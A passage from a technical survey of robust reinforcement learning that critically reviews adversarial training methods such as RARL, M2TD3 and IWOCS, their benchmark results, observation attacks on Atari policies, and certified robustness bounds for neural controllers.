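where $s'$ is the next state observed in training and $V(z)$ is the value of the best action in state $z$. The nominal kernel enters only through a plain average, so a single next state gives an unbiased target. The square root that causes bias with χ² sets doesn't appear.

Wang and Zou prove that the table converges to the optimal robust values with probability 1 if every state-action pair keeps recurring and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The number of samples needed is of the same order as for ordinary Q-learning. No comparable theorem exists for RARL in this setting.

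The RARL adversary had the same power, choosing the next state with probability $R$. RARL alternated between training the agent by Q-learning against a fixed adversary and training the adversary against a fixed agent. After each round of training, the current policies ran in a test environment that sometimes sent the taxi to the state with the lowest learned value. Robust Q-learning collected more reward than RARL, and its results varied less.

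This supports the view that alternation is the weak point, because both methods used tables and faced the same kind of uncertainty. But the test could have been stricter. It used learned values to pick the worst state, and if those values were wrong, the taxi went to a state that wasn't the worst. The problem is small enough to compute each policy's exact robust value by repeating the worst-case update, which would have shown how far each method was from the optimum.

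*Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) trains an actor and a critic on finite coin-tossing and inventory problems and compares the results with exact robust dynamic programming. It also includes an example with continuous states, which its main theory does not cover. The reference solution for that example comes from a related problem that uses a penalty instead of a fixed uncertainty set.

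A reference solution must solve the same problem that is used in the test. In the cart-pole experiment of Ghosh and colleagues, the tabular solver was exact only for its own table. When they varied the length of the pole, their network with an uncertainty radius of 0.6 earned 150% to 300% more reward than the tabular solver over most of the range.

### From linear controllers to neural policies

If alternating training can make a one-dimensional linear system unstable, with exact gradients and a known solution nearby, then there is no general guarantee that it finds a robust policy. Using a neural network doesn't restore the guarantee, because a network can represent a linear rule and could fail in the same way.

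The counterexample doesn't show that RARL will fail on a particular robot, and the experiments by Pinto and colleagues remain evidence about the robots they tested. Pinto and colleagues limited the adversary's forces, kept each policy update small and gave the adversary the exact negative of the agent's reward. Their agent therefore had no penalty on the disturbance to exploit, unlike the linear-quadratic agent that started from −6.6. Short training turns may also have kept the agent and adversary from overshooting.

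Success on the small problems is even weaker evidence about networks. The double-loop proof relies on every point where both gradients vanish being an equilibrium, which is a special property of the linear-quadratic game. A network can have many such points that are not equilibria. The proof also needs a robustly stabilising start, and nothing guarantees that a randomly initialised network provides one. The inner loop must find the exact worst disturbance, whereas a neural adversary may stop at a weak one.

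The small problems are still useful for choosing between algorithms. An engineer can check in a few seconds whether a method diverges on the quadratic game. If it does, the engineer would need a reason to expect it not to diverge on a harder game.

### Recent attempts to stabilise adversarial training

Much recent work makes the adversary less extreme, and the quadratic game shows why this can help. With $\alpha=3$, suppose we add a penalty of $2y^2$ to the adversary's objective. Its best response is then $y=-x/2$ instead of $y=-3x/2$, and each round of alternating best responses multiplies the error by 0.75 instead of 2.25, so the players converge. However, the adversary no longer finds the real worst case. Against $x=1$, it chooses $y=-0.5$, where the original payoff is −2.25, although $y=-1.5$ would lower it to −3.25.

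*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses a penalty to keep the adversary's traffic scenarios close to a reference distribution. It proves that, with this penalty, alternating updates form a contraction and converge to the equilibrium of the penalised game, but only in an idealised setting with exact updates.

*Taming the Adversary* (2026) divides the agent's cost by the size of the disturbance, so the adversary gains less from larger disturbances. The agent's update follows the gradient of its own cost alone, with a different step size, whereas in the linear-quadratic game the agent's objective also subtracts a penalty on the disturbance.

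Other methods try to stabilize the critics. *UACER* (2025) attributes instability to the alternating updates and trains an ensemble of critics to cope with it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RACER, a method that reduces the adversary's reward when the robot is close to falling and adds a term to the critics' loss to discourage the two critics from disagreeing too much.

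Wu and colleagues tested RACER on four simulated tasks with five seeds each. After training, they froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it, which is a better test than reusing the adversary from training. RACER had the highest average score on all four tasks, but the results varied a lot between seeds. On a task in which a one-legged robot has to stand, RACER scored 190 with a standard deviation of 191, while RARL scored 153 with a standard deviation of 112. RACER's lead over the next-best adversarial method was at most about 1.4 times the standard error on any task. Wu and colleagues also describe RACER's results as less variable, but at least one other adversarial method had a smaller spread on three of the four tasks.

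The robust optimum for these four tasks is unknown, so the scores rank the methods but don't measure how close any of them came to the optimum.

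## Benchmark results for neural policies

A trained network is not the robust optimum that the theory describes if another policy has a better worst case over the same uncertainty set. A benchmark can show this even when nobody knows the best achievable worst case.

### M2TD3 and domain randomisation on 19 tasks

M2TD3 searches for the worst physical parameters while it trains the policy. Tanabe and colleagues tested it on 19 tasks using six simulated systems, including a four-legged "ant", a running "half-cheetah", a one-legged hopper and a pole on a cart. Each task has one, two or three uncertain masses or friction coefficients, as indicated by the number in its name. Two extra tasks, labelled "Small", use a narrower range of parameter values.

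Each method trained ten policies on each task. Each policy was tested on every combination of ten equally spaced values per parameter, so tasks with one, two or three parameters had 10, 100 or 1,000 settings, with 30 episodes at each. A policy's worst-case score is its lowest average return at any setting. The table gives the mean worst-case score of the ten policies, with its standard error, for nine of the tasks. "Ordinary" refers to TD3, the method M2TD3 extends, trained only at the reference parameters.

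| Task | M2TD3, worst case | Domain randomisation, worst case | Ordinary, worst case | M2TD3, average | Domain randomisation, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 1 | 3,840 ± 100 | 3,510 ± 80 | 2,220 ± 500 | 4,510 | 5,250 |
| Ant 2 | 4,130 ± 110 | 1,640 ± 130 | 1,590 ± 80 | 5,440 | 6,320 |
| Ant 3 | 100 ± 100 | −320 ± 30 | −99 ± 113 | 2,660 | 3,620 |
| HalfCheetah 1 | 3,140 ± 100 | 3,190 ± 80 | −340 ± 40 | 3,890 | 5,930 |
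| Small HalfCheetah 1 | 5,270 ± 120 | 6,760 ± 180 | 30 ± 110 | 6,000 | 8,110 |
| Hopper 1 | 621 ± 45 | 528 ± 255 | 400 ± 20 | 2,680 | 2,570 |
| Small Hopper 1 | 2,880 ± 320 | 3,420 ± 110 | 2,840 ± 220 | 2,960 | 3,440 |
| InvertedPendulum 1 | 822 ± 113 | 318 ± 110 | 24 ± 10 | 966 | 932 |
| Walker 2 | 3,140 ± 390 | 2,310 ± 500 | 280 ± 70 | 4,720 | 4,540 |

M2TD3 had better mean worst-case performance than domain randomisation on 13 of the 19 tasks, and on seven of them its lead was more than twice the standard error. Domain randomisation did better on the other six, but its lead was that large only on Small HalfCheetah 1. Domain randomisation also had the higher average return on 13 tasks, as expected from a method that trains for the average. These results are good evidence that M2TD3 improves the worst case on some tasks, often with a lower average return.

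On Ant 3, M2TD3 averaged 2,660 points but had a worst case of 100. Its lead over ordinary training there was about 1.3 times the standard error, so the search for worst cases may not have helped. The score doesn't show whether another controller could do much better with the worst combination of masses.

The learning method also made a big difference. RARL and M3DDPG, the older adversarial methods in the comparison, ran on DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, so Tanabe and colleagues also ran their own method on DDPG. That version still beat RARL on all 19 tasks, but its worst-case performance was lower than that of domain randomisation with TD3 on 12 of them.

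### Trained networks that fall short of the optimum

On Small HalfCheetah 1, domain randomisation outscored M2TD3 by 1,490 points, about seven times the standard error of the difference. M2TD3's mean score over ten networks has a standard error of 120, so none of those networks can have scored above about 6,500. At least one domain-randomised network scored 6,760 or more. Both methods used policy networks of the same size, so M2TD3's network could have represented that better policy.

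The tests covered only ten friction values, so the domain-randomised networks might do much worse at some value in between. If they don't, none of the M2TD3 networks is the optimal robust policy for this task. The evidence is weaker on Small Hopper 1, where domain randomisation's lead of 540 points is only 1.6 times its standard error. M2TD3 also did no better than ordinary training on that task.

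The two ant tasks provide another check. In Ant 1, only the mass of the torso is uncertain, while in Ant 2 the mass of one leg is uncertain too. Ant 2's uncertainty set contains Ant 1's, so no policy can have a higher robust value on Ant 2 than on Ant 1. Yet the policies that M2TD3 trained for Ant 2 scored 4,130, against 3,840 for those it trained for Ant 1. The difference is almost twice its standard error. If the difference is real, training on Ant 2 produced better policies for Ant 1 than training on Ant 1 did, perhaps because the Ant 2 training lasted twice as long.

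Tanabe and colleagues also tried a softer version of M2TD3, which trains on a weighted average over the candidate worst cases instead of the worst one alone. Its mean worst-case return was higher than M2TD3's on nine tasks and lower on ten, and none of the nine improvements exceeded twice the standard error. A softer objective could not improve the worst-case return of an exact solver, but a neural network may do better with an objective that is easier to optimise.

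### The RRLS benchmark

In the RRLS benchmark, Zouitine and colleagues compared five methods on five of the same robots, each with three uncertain parameters. They trained ten networks per method for 5 million steps and ran five episodes at each of 1,000 settings. They rescaled the scores so that ordinary TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1 on every task. The table shows means over the five tasks. The ± figures are standard deviations between training runs, averaged over the tasks.

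| Method | Worst case | Average over all settings |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 1.01 | 1.00 ± 0.59 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
| RARL | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |
| Ordinary TD3 | 0.00 ± 0.60 | 0.00 ± 0.68 |
| Action-noise training | −0.58 ± 0.45 | −0.58 ± 0.15 |

The spreads are about as large as the differences between methods, and Zouitine and colleagues write that high variance often prevents statistical conclusions. RARL did better than ordinary training in the worst case but worse on average. They take this as an example of a robust method whose policies may be of little practical use.

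Much of the spread comes from one task, in which a humanoid has to stand up. The mean worst-case score was 71,901 for M2TD3 and 64,577 for ordinary TD3, so one rescaled unit is 7,324 points. The standard deviation between M2TD3 runs was 24,317 points, more than three units. Action-noise training had a rescaled score of −2.22 on this task. Excluding the task would raise that method's mean from −0.58 to −0.18 and the mean for domain randomisation to 0.64.

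The performance of policies trained with action noise also depends heavily on the type of disturbance. In training, an adversary interferes with the robot's actions, whereas the tests changed masses and friction. On the half-cheetah, the policies scored 10,990 against the adversaries they had trained with, but −819 at their worst tested combination of masses and friction.

Robust value iteration assumes rectangular uncertainty sets, but the parameter sets in RRLS are not rectangular. If a method built on robust value iteration scores low, the score alone doesn't show whether the cause is this mismatch or a poor solution to the problem.

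On the three-parameter ant task, M2TD3's worst-case return was 2,323 in RRLS but 100 in the original study, although RRLS used the original M2TD3 code and both studies list the same parameter ranges. Average returns on this task were also about twice as high in RRLS, for both M2TD3 and domain randomisation. The simulator or its settings probably differed, so it would be wrong to compare scores between the two studies.

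### IWOCS on a grid and on simulated robots

IWOCS solves an ordinary MDP for one transition kernel at a time, combines the solutions into a candidate policy and adds that policy's worst kernel to the list of kernels to solve, instead of training against an adversary. The IWOCS paper, by Zouitine and colleagues, first tests the method on a small grid that can be solved exactly. An agent walks to a goal through one of three corridors, losing a point per step, and wind may push it back. The probability of a push is $\alpha$ in the shortest corridor, $\alpha^3$ in the second and $\alpha^6$ in the third. The uncertainty set contains 25 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5.

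The program solved each ordinary problem by value iteration and tried all 25 winds to find the worst one for its current policy. It found the worst case after two rounds and reached the same value as robust value iteration. The problem is easy for this method, though, because the strongest wind is probably the worst everywhere on the grid. If so, solving the ordinary problem once, with that wind, gives the robust policy.

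IWOCS can miss the robust value. Suppose the agent can take a safe 0.6 points or continue to a second choice between left and right. Under one kernel, left gives 1 point and right gives 0, and under the other the rewards are swapped. The ordinary solution for each kernel picks the better action for that kernel, so continuing is worth 1 under both, and IWOCS chooses to continue. At the second choice, each action has a minimum value of 0 across the two kernels, so the worst case is 0 whichever action IWOCS picks. The kernel that produces this worst case is already on the list, so the search cannot improve the policy further, although taking the safe option would guarantee 0.6.

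The neural version replaces value iteration with soft actor-critic (SAC) and adds several parts that the tabular version doesn't need:

- A critic's estimates are unreliable in states missing from its training data. The program therefore trains a model to predict the next state and ignores a critic wherever the prediction error is above a threshold.
- In each state, the program uses the stored policy whose own critic gives the lowest value. If it has ruled out all the critics, a fallback policy trained by domain randomisation takes over.
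- An evolutionary search looks for the worst parameters. A second version, IWOCS*, searches a grid instead.

Excluding the evolutionary search, training used 4 or 5 million steps in total, as in the study by Tanabe and colleagues. With the published settings, one search runs 600 episodes for each of ten thresholds, which can add millions of simulator steps.

With the evolutionary search, IWOCS had a better mean worst case than M2TD3 on six of 11 tasks. The largest gain was on Hopper 2, where IWOCS scored 3,268 and IWOCS* scored 3,358, against 533 for M2TD3. The fallback policy already had a worst case of 3,350 before any training on worst cases, and each of the ten listed runs stopped after one round without improving on it, so almost all of this gain came from domain randomisation. SAC trained only at the reference parameters also beat M2TD3, with 1,400 points, so the choice of learning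 method or software probably explains part of the difference.

The rounds helped more on HalfCheetah 2, where the worst-case score rose from 1,570 for the fallback policy to about 3,020. M2TD3 scored 2,610. On each task, all ten runs have the same reported starting score, so they apparently shared one fallback policy. If so, the spread between runs understates how much the results would vary across repeats of the whole procedure.

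Premature stopping is easiest to see on HumanoidStandup 2. In four of ten runs, the new policy's worst case was the combination of masses it had just trained on, so the program stopped. The combined policy scored 56,700 at those masses, the same as the fallback policy, although the table lists returns of 138,000 to 158,100 for the newly trained policies. Perhaps the program classified the new critic as unreliable and left the fallback policy in control. The other six runs ended with worst cases between 68,800 and 74,600.

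The paper's main result is an average 2.04-fold improvement over M2TD3. This figure relies on rescaled scores, which are a worse guide than the raw scores because they use the wrong units for ordinary TD3 on five of the 11 tasks. On Ant 3, for example, the calculation uses −990 points instead of −99.

### Parameters that change slowly

Some parameters change gradually, for instance as a robot's joint wears, rather than staying fixed or jumping at every step. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) lets nature change the parameters during an episode but limits the size of each change. In the experiments, every parameter's range was rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the limit was 0.001 per step, so moving one parameter across its whole range would take at least 1,000 steps, a full episode.

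The value of a state now depends on the current parameters, because they determine which parameters nature can choose next. If the policy can observe the parameters, adding them to the state makes the worst-case update a contraction again. If it can't, an optimal policy that depends only on the current state may not exist, and repeated updates may not converge. Zouitine and colleagues added the limit to M2TD3 and trained networks with and without access to the parameters. For the slow-change test, they trained a new adversary for 5 million steps against each finished policy. The table uses the same scaling as RRLS, with 0 for ordinary TD3 and 1 for M2TD3 in each test.

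| Method | Worst case, fixed parameters | Slowly changing parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Limited adversary, policy sees the parameters | 0.39 ± 0.97 | 3.07 ± 0.81 |
| Limited adversary, policy sees only the state | 1.02 ± 0.68 | 2.90 ± 0.40 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 1.01 | 1.00 ± 0.58 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.47 ± 0.54 |

The contraction theorem covers only the version that observes the parameters, and this version had the lowest mean score in the fixed-parameter table. A policy that observes the parameters can ignore them, so the best such policy is at least as good as the best policy that doesn't observe them. The low score may therefore reflect incomplete training, but the spreads are too wide to tell. The fixed-parameter scores of M2TD3 and domain randomisation are identical to those in RRLS, so they come from the same runs and don't count as a replication.

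When the parameters changed slowly, domain randomisation did better than M2TD3. The scores in this test are close to the average-case scores in the same paper, which are 1.68 for domain randomisation and 2.91 for the limited adversary without extra information. This suggests that an adversary restricted to such small changes did little more harm than fixed parameters chosen at random. The result is still useful for a joint that wears slowly, but it is weak evidence of how the policies perform under the worst fixed parameters.

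### Results from 2025 and 2026

Two newer methods, UACER and RACER, train policies against an adversary that pushes the robot. For most of its results, *UACER* measures "robustness" as the average return over a range of masses and friction coefficients, with no adversary present. A policy can have a high average return and still fail badly at one setting.

The paper also includes a stricter test, in which a new adversary trains against each finished policy. UACER had the highest mean return on all four tasks, with five runs each. On a walking task it scored 342 ± 8, compared with 258 ± 50 for RARL, the next best. Its lead was smaller on a running task, where it scored 313 ± 30 and the next-best method scored 293 ± 42. The paper labels the figures after ± as standard errors, but they are probably standard deviations. Returns on these tasks can't be negative, so the standard error of five runs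 can't exceed their mean, yet RARL's result on a third task is 107 ± 183.

*UACER* also states that its method "inherits" a guarantee of converging to an equilibrium from RARL and two later methods. RARL has no such guarantee, and *UACER* itself cites the linear-quadratic study by Zhang, Hu and Başar in which RARL fails. The theorem in *UACER* covers only how the method combines several critics. It assumes that each critic gives the correct value on average, which nobody has established for critics trained this way.

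RACER, a method by Wu and colleagues, weakens its adversary when the robot is close to falling. On the walking task, they compared this rule with one that strengthens the adversary near a fall and one that ignores the risk of falling. Weakening the adversary led to higher returns over five runs, while strengthening it made training much less stable. They argue that a robot that keeps falling collects little useful data.

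As with the softer version of M2TD3, training no longer optimizes worst-case performance, so a fair comparison requires testing every trained policy against the same strong adversary.

### What the lowest score on a grid measures

The lowest true return on a grid is only an upper bound on a policy's robust value, as with the robot arm's test loads. On Ant 1, the ten tested torso masses are 0.32 apart. If a policy fails only in a band of masses 0.16 wide, at a random place in the range, the grid misses the failure about half the time. With three parameters, a grid misses a region half a step wide in each direction about seven times in eight. Worst cases also occur away from the ends of the ranges. On HumanoidStandup 2, IWOCS stopped at a value inside the range for both masses.

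Chance variation between episodes has the opposite effect, because the lowest of many noisy averages tends to be too low. Suppose a policy is equally good at all 1,000 settings and its episode returns have a standard deviation of 100. With 30 episodes per setting, the lowest average will be about 59 points below the true value. With five episodes, as in RRLS, it will be about 145 points below. The reported minimum may therefore be too high or too low, so it isn't a guarantee.

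A proved limit on how quickly the return changes would turn the grid minimum into a bound. If the expected return on Ant 1 can't change by more than $C$ points per unit of torso mass, then

$$\text{robust value}\ \ge\ \text{lowest expected return on the grid}-0.16\,C,$$

because every mass in the range is within about 0.16 of a tested one. For a policy with a grid minimum of 3,840 and $C=5{,}000$, the bound is about 3,030, less an allowance for sampling error.

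Proving a value for $C$ is the hard part. Differences in return between neighbouring tested masses give only a minimum value for $C$, and the return may drop steeply at the mass where the robot begins to fall. A finer grid tightens the bound, but halving the spacing raises the number of settings from 10 to 19 with one parameter, and from 1,000 to 6,859 with three.

### Averages over training runs

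A mean over ten training runs describes the training method and may not be close to any single network's score. For IWOCS* on HumanoidStandup 2, the reported mean worst case is 66,200, but four of the ten runs ended at 56,700 and the other six at 68,800 or more.

On InvertedPendulum 1, M2TD3's mean worst-case return was 822, with a standard error of 113 across ten trained networks. Because returns cannot exceed 1,000, a standard error this large means that at least one network had a worst case below 500, and an engineer who trained only one network could have ended up with a result that poor.

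Averaging returns across controllers before taking the minimum can also hide poor worst-case performance. Suppose one controller for the robot arm earns 90 points with a 1 kg load and 10 with a 3 kg load, while a second does the reverse. Their average return is 50 points at both loads, although each controller has a worst case of 10. Tanabe and colleagues avoid this problem in their table by finding each network's minimum before averaging. Their graphs average the networks at each setting first, so the lowest point of a curve can be higher than every network's worst case.

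## Attacks on trained policies and guarantees checked on them

A benchmark tests a policy in conditions chosen beforehand. Once training ends and the network is fixed, an engineer can also search for conditions in which that network fails, or try to prove that it can't fail within stated limits. Many of the best-known attacks change the policy's observations but not the dynamics, so their results are only indirect evidence about robustness to uncertain transition kernels.

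### Altered observations and altered dynamics

Suppose an angle sensor on a robot arm reads two degrees too high. A given torque still moves the arm as it did in training, but the policy chooses a torque for a posture the arm isn't in. If instead the arm carries a heavier load than in training, the policy receives the correct posture, but its usual torque moves the arm less. A policy that handles one of these problems well may still fail at the other.

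In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) model an adversary that can show the policy any state from a set $B(s)$ instead of the true state $s$. For example, $B(s)$ might contain all readings within the sensor's margin of error. The policy acts on the false state, but the process continues from the true one.

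With an sa-rectangular uncertainty set, one deterministic policy is best from every starting state, but with false observations there may be no best policy among those that depend only on the current observation. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99, in which the adversary can show any state in place of any other. The second action earns a point in state 1, and the first action earns a point in states 2 and 3. A policy given the true state can earn a point at every step, for a return of 100. The adversary can make the same policy choose the wrong action every time, which reduces its return to 0. Choosing actions at random gives an expected return of 50 whatever the adversary does.

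The policy that always takes the first action has a return of 100 from states 2 and 3, because the process then alternates between them. Its return from state 1 is 0, because the process never leaves that state. No other policy can guarantee 100 from states 2 and 3, so no policy is best from all three states.

Evaluating a fixed policy is easier. The adversary's choice of false observation in effect selects the policy's action from a limited list, and its choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another. Zhang and colleagues prove that a worst-case update over $B(s)$ is a contraction, so repeating it converges to the policy's value against the strongest adversary. If the states fit in a table and the dynamics are known, we can therefore calculate how much a trained network can lose to false observations.

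For larger problems, they prove a bound. If no false observation changes the policy's action probabilities by more than $d$ in total variation, the policy's value falls by at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\,d,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is $19{,}802\,d$. No policy can lose more than 100 here, so the bound is useful only if $d$ is below about 0.005, which means that a false reading may shift at most half a percentage point of probability between actions. Zhang and colleagues use the bound mainly as a reason to train networks with a penalty on changes in their actions.

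### Korkmaz's attacks on adversarially trained policies

Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested policies adversarially trained with that penalty on Atari games, where the observation is a picture of the screen. The attack took one state from an episode played by an ordinary policy and computed a small change to the picture that would alter that policy's action. It then added the same change to every frame shown to the adversarially trained policy. The attacker therefore needed no access to the adversarially trained policy's network.

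The table gives the average loss over ten episodes, as a percentage of the gap between a normal score and the score for always choosing the worst action. The random noise had the same overall size as the computed changes.

| Game | Random noise | Change computed in the same game | Change computed in another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 2% | 40% | 55% |
| Pong | 2% | 100% | 66% |
| BankHeist | 6% | 76% | 24% |

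A later study by Korkmaz (2023), *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, used image changes that require no knowledge of any policy. These included blur, compression artefacts, altered brightness and contrast, a slight perspective change, a rotation of a few degrees and a shift of one or two pixels. The study compared ordinary deep Q-learning on BankHeist and Pong with two adversarial training methods, that of Zhang and colleagues and the newer RADIAL.

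The policy lost at least 80% in 35 of the 36 combinations of two games, six changes and three training methods. The exception favoured adversarial training, as the network trained by Zhang and colleagues' method lost 0.3% when the BankHeist screen was blurred, compared with 98% for the ordinary network. In Pong, every policy lost at least 99% when the screen was rotated by three degrees.

These figures show that adversarial training gave little protection against such changes, but they don't show that it made the networks more fragile. Evidence that it did comes from a second set of tests, in which Korkmaz varied the size of each change. Adding a constant between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel value made the adversarially trained policy collapse almost completely but hardly affected the ordinary one. A finding in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) may explain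 this. The smallest changes that alter an adversarially trained policy's actions are concentrated in low spatial frequencies, meaning they vary slowly across the picture. A uniform change in brightness is an extreme case because it doesn't vary across the picture at all.

These results show that, in a few Atari games, protection against tiny changes to each pixel didn't carry over to other small changes to the picture, and that under some of those changes the protected policies did worse than ordinary ones. Korkmaz, in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concludes from them that adversarial training is neither safe nor robust, and that ordinary policies generalise better. That paper adds no new experiments, and the existing ones don't support a conclusion that broad.

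Zhang and colleagues trained their Atari networks to withstand changes of at most 1 in each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. A brightness shift of 3.1 on that scale is more than three times the limit, and moving the picture by a pixel changes the values along every edge by far more. The changes computed from a single state had a limit on their sum of squares, so they too could alter a few pixels a lot. None of these attacks therefore contradicts a guarantee for changes of at most 1 per pixel, but they show that this limit excludes changes that a person would barely notice.

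Adversarial training does not always make a policy worse when there is no attack. On a simulated humanoid, one of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained with their penalty averaged 6,624 points without an attack, compared with 5,271 for ordinary training.

### What an attack can prove

Like any other test, an attack gives only an upper bound on a policy's worst-case performance over the changes the attacker can make. A successful attack can therefore refute a guarantee, but the guarantee may still be false if the attack fails.

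In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a one-legged hopper, the results depended heavily on the attack, even though every attack had the same limit on how far it could change each sensor reading. The critic attack uses the value estimates learned during training. The strongest attack trains a new critic for the attack and also searches for observations that change the policy's action as much as possible.

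| Average return | Ordinary network | Network trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3,168 | 3,704 |
| Random changes | 2,915 | 3,709 |
| Critic attack | 1,799 | 3,698 |
| Strongest attack | 734 | 1,224 |

An engineer who ran only the critic attack on the second network would have seen almost no loss in return, but the strongest attack tried reduced its return by two thirds. An even stronger attack may exist.

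Two networks trained on Pong with different versions of the penalty both kept the highest possible score, 21, under attack. A calculation on the finished networks proved that no permitted change could alter the first network's action in any frame of the test episodes, but it couldn't prove this for a single frame of the second. The second network's perfect score under attack doesn't prove that it is safe against every permitted change, though it may be just as safe as the first, because the calculation can miss frames where no permitted change would alter the action.

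Training affected how often the check succeeded. The network that passed was trained with a penalty computed from similar bounds, which kept those bounds tight. But the proof depends only on the check of the finished weights, so it would be just as valid for a network trained another way that passed the same check.

Proofs about a policy's actions rarely guarantee its return. In Pong, the check succeeded for every action in the test episodes, so an adversary can't change those episodes or their scores. In BankHeist, though, it succeeded for 98.4% of actions, and in RoadRunner for 47.5%. A single altered action can lead to states outside the test episodes, which the check didn't cover. Zhang and colleagues write that, for most reinforcement learning tasks, the dynamics and rewards are too complex for the reward to be certified.

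### Bounds on a network's action values

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of calculation to choose actions. They start with an ordinary deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action, and leave its weights unchanged. At every step, their program does the following:

1. It adds and subtracts the largest possible error from each sensor reading, which gives an interval for each input.
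2. It passes these intervals through the network one layer at a time. If a ReLU's input is certain to be positive, the ReLU passes it on, and if it is certain to be negative, the output is zero. If the sign is uncertain, the program encloses the output between two parallel lines.
3. It combines the lines into a lower bound on the network's value for each action, valid for every true state consistent with the readings.
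4. It takes the action with the highest lower bound.

For example, if a ReLU's input $z$ lies between −1 and 3, its output lies between $0.75z$ and $0.75(z+1)$. The lower line reaches −0.75 at $z=-1$, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. These gaps add up over the layers and widen as the sensor error grows.

Suppose a robot approaching a pedestrian can drive on or slow down. At the observed position, the network's value is 8 for driving on and 5.5 for slowing down. Over all positions within the sensor's error, the bounds are 2 to 9 for driving on and 5 to 6 for slowing down. An ordinary program drives on, but the program of Everett and colleagues slows down, which has the higher lower bound. It also certifies that, according to the network's values, the best action for the true position is at most $9-5=4$ better than slowing down.

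In balancing a pole on a cart, false readings lowered the ordinary network's score from 200 to 105, and the new rule restored it to 200. In simulated encounters with pedestrians, the rule reduced collisions. Calculating the bounds raised the time per decision from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds on a network with two layers of 64 units. When the assumed error was small, slower but tighter bounds led to the same action more than 99% of the time.

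The main drawback is excessive caution. As the assumed error grows, the robot stays farther from the other agent, and at the largest error tested it runs away and never reaches its goal.

The certificate covers the network's estimates, which may differ from the returns the robot would earn. Everett and colleagues assume that training has found the true optimal values. If the network is wrong by up to $\alpha$, they explain, the bounds must widen by $\alpha$. Nobody has proved such an error bound for this kind of network, and they call convergence a major open problem. Even exact optimal values assume that the robot sees the true state and acts optimally from the next step on, but the sensor errors continue. In the example, the lower bound of 5 for slowing down therefore does not guarantee a return of 5.

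Everett and colleagues list certified protection against uncertain dynamics as an open question. They ran one related experiment, in which the other agent deliberately tried to hit the robot. Assuming a larger error in that agent's position reduced collisions, but no proof covers this use.

### Projecting actions onto a stabilising set

Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies*, do prove a result about uncertain dynamics. In their main setting, the state $x$ changes at the rate

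$$\dot x=Ax+Bu+Gw,\qquad \|w\|\le\|Cx+Du\|,$$

where $u$ is the action and $w$ is an unknown disturbance. The matrices are known. The disturbance may depend on the state and action in any way within its limit, so it can represent errors in the model as well as outside forces.

Before training, a program finds a linear controller and a matrix $P$ by solving a convex optimisation problem. The quantity $V(x)=x^\top Px$ measures how far the system is from its target. With the linear controller, $V$ shrinks at a rate of at least $\alpha$ under every permitted disturbance. Such a function is called a Lyapunov function, and its existence proves that the system returns to its target.

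The linear controller is usually one of many controllers that make $V$ shrink fast enough. In each state, Donti and colleagues calculate the set of all actions that make $V$ shrink fast enough under the worst disturbance. A neural network proposes an action, and a final layer replaces it with the closest action in the set. The set is never empty because it always contains the linear controller's action.

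As a one-dimensional example, let $\dot x=x+u+w$ with $|w|\le 0.5|x|$, $V=x^2$ and $\alpha=1$. At $x=2$, the worst disturbance is $w=1$, so $V$ changes at the rate $2x\dot x=4(3+u)$. This rate must be at most $-\alpha V=-4$, so the action $u$ must be at most −4. The final layer therefore changes a network output of −2.5 to −4 but leaves an output of −6 unchanged.

The proof holds for any network weights, so it guarantees stability for a network with random weights as well as a trained one. Donti and colleagues could therefore train their networks for low average cost, without an adversary. In their tests, the networks with the final layer stayed stable throughout training, while RARL often became unstable.

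The experiments compared the methods on five simulated systems. Each policy faced its own adversary, which used gradient descent to search for the most harmful disturbance, looking 40 steps ahead. The table gives the average cost over 50 episodes (lower is better), first under ordinary dynamics and then under the adversary. PPO is a standard deep reinforcement learning method without protection against disturbances, and the projected network was also trained with PPO.

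| System | PPO | RARL | Robust linear controller | Projected network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, limit on $w$ depends on the state only | 21 / unstable | 27 / unstable | 253 / 1,009 | 33 / 2,321 |
| Synthetic, limit also depends on the action | 82 / unstable | 147 / unstable | 199 / 1,900 | 80 / 1,669 |
| Cart-pole | 7.2 / 172.1 | 8.3 / 41.2 | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
| Quadrotor | 7.7 / 137.6 | 12.2 / 63.1 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
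| Microgrid | 0.61 / unstable | 0.67 / 2.17 | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

RARL's failures on the synthetic systems show that those two agents are not stable under the permitted disturbances. RARL did much better on the other three systems, and matched the robust linear controller on cart-pole and the quadrotor. But the failure of the attacks on those three systems doesn't prove that its agents there are stable.

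The projected network had a lower cost than the robust linear controller on all five systems under ordinary dynamics, and on three of them under the adversary. But on the microgrid, its cost under the adversary was nine times that of the linear controller and four times that of RARL. The guarantee covers stability and does not bound the network's cost relative to another controller's.

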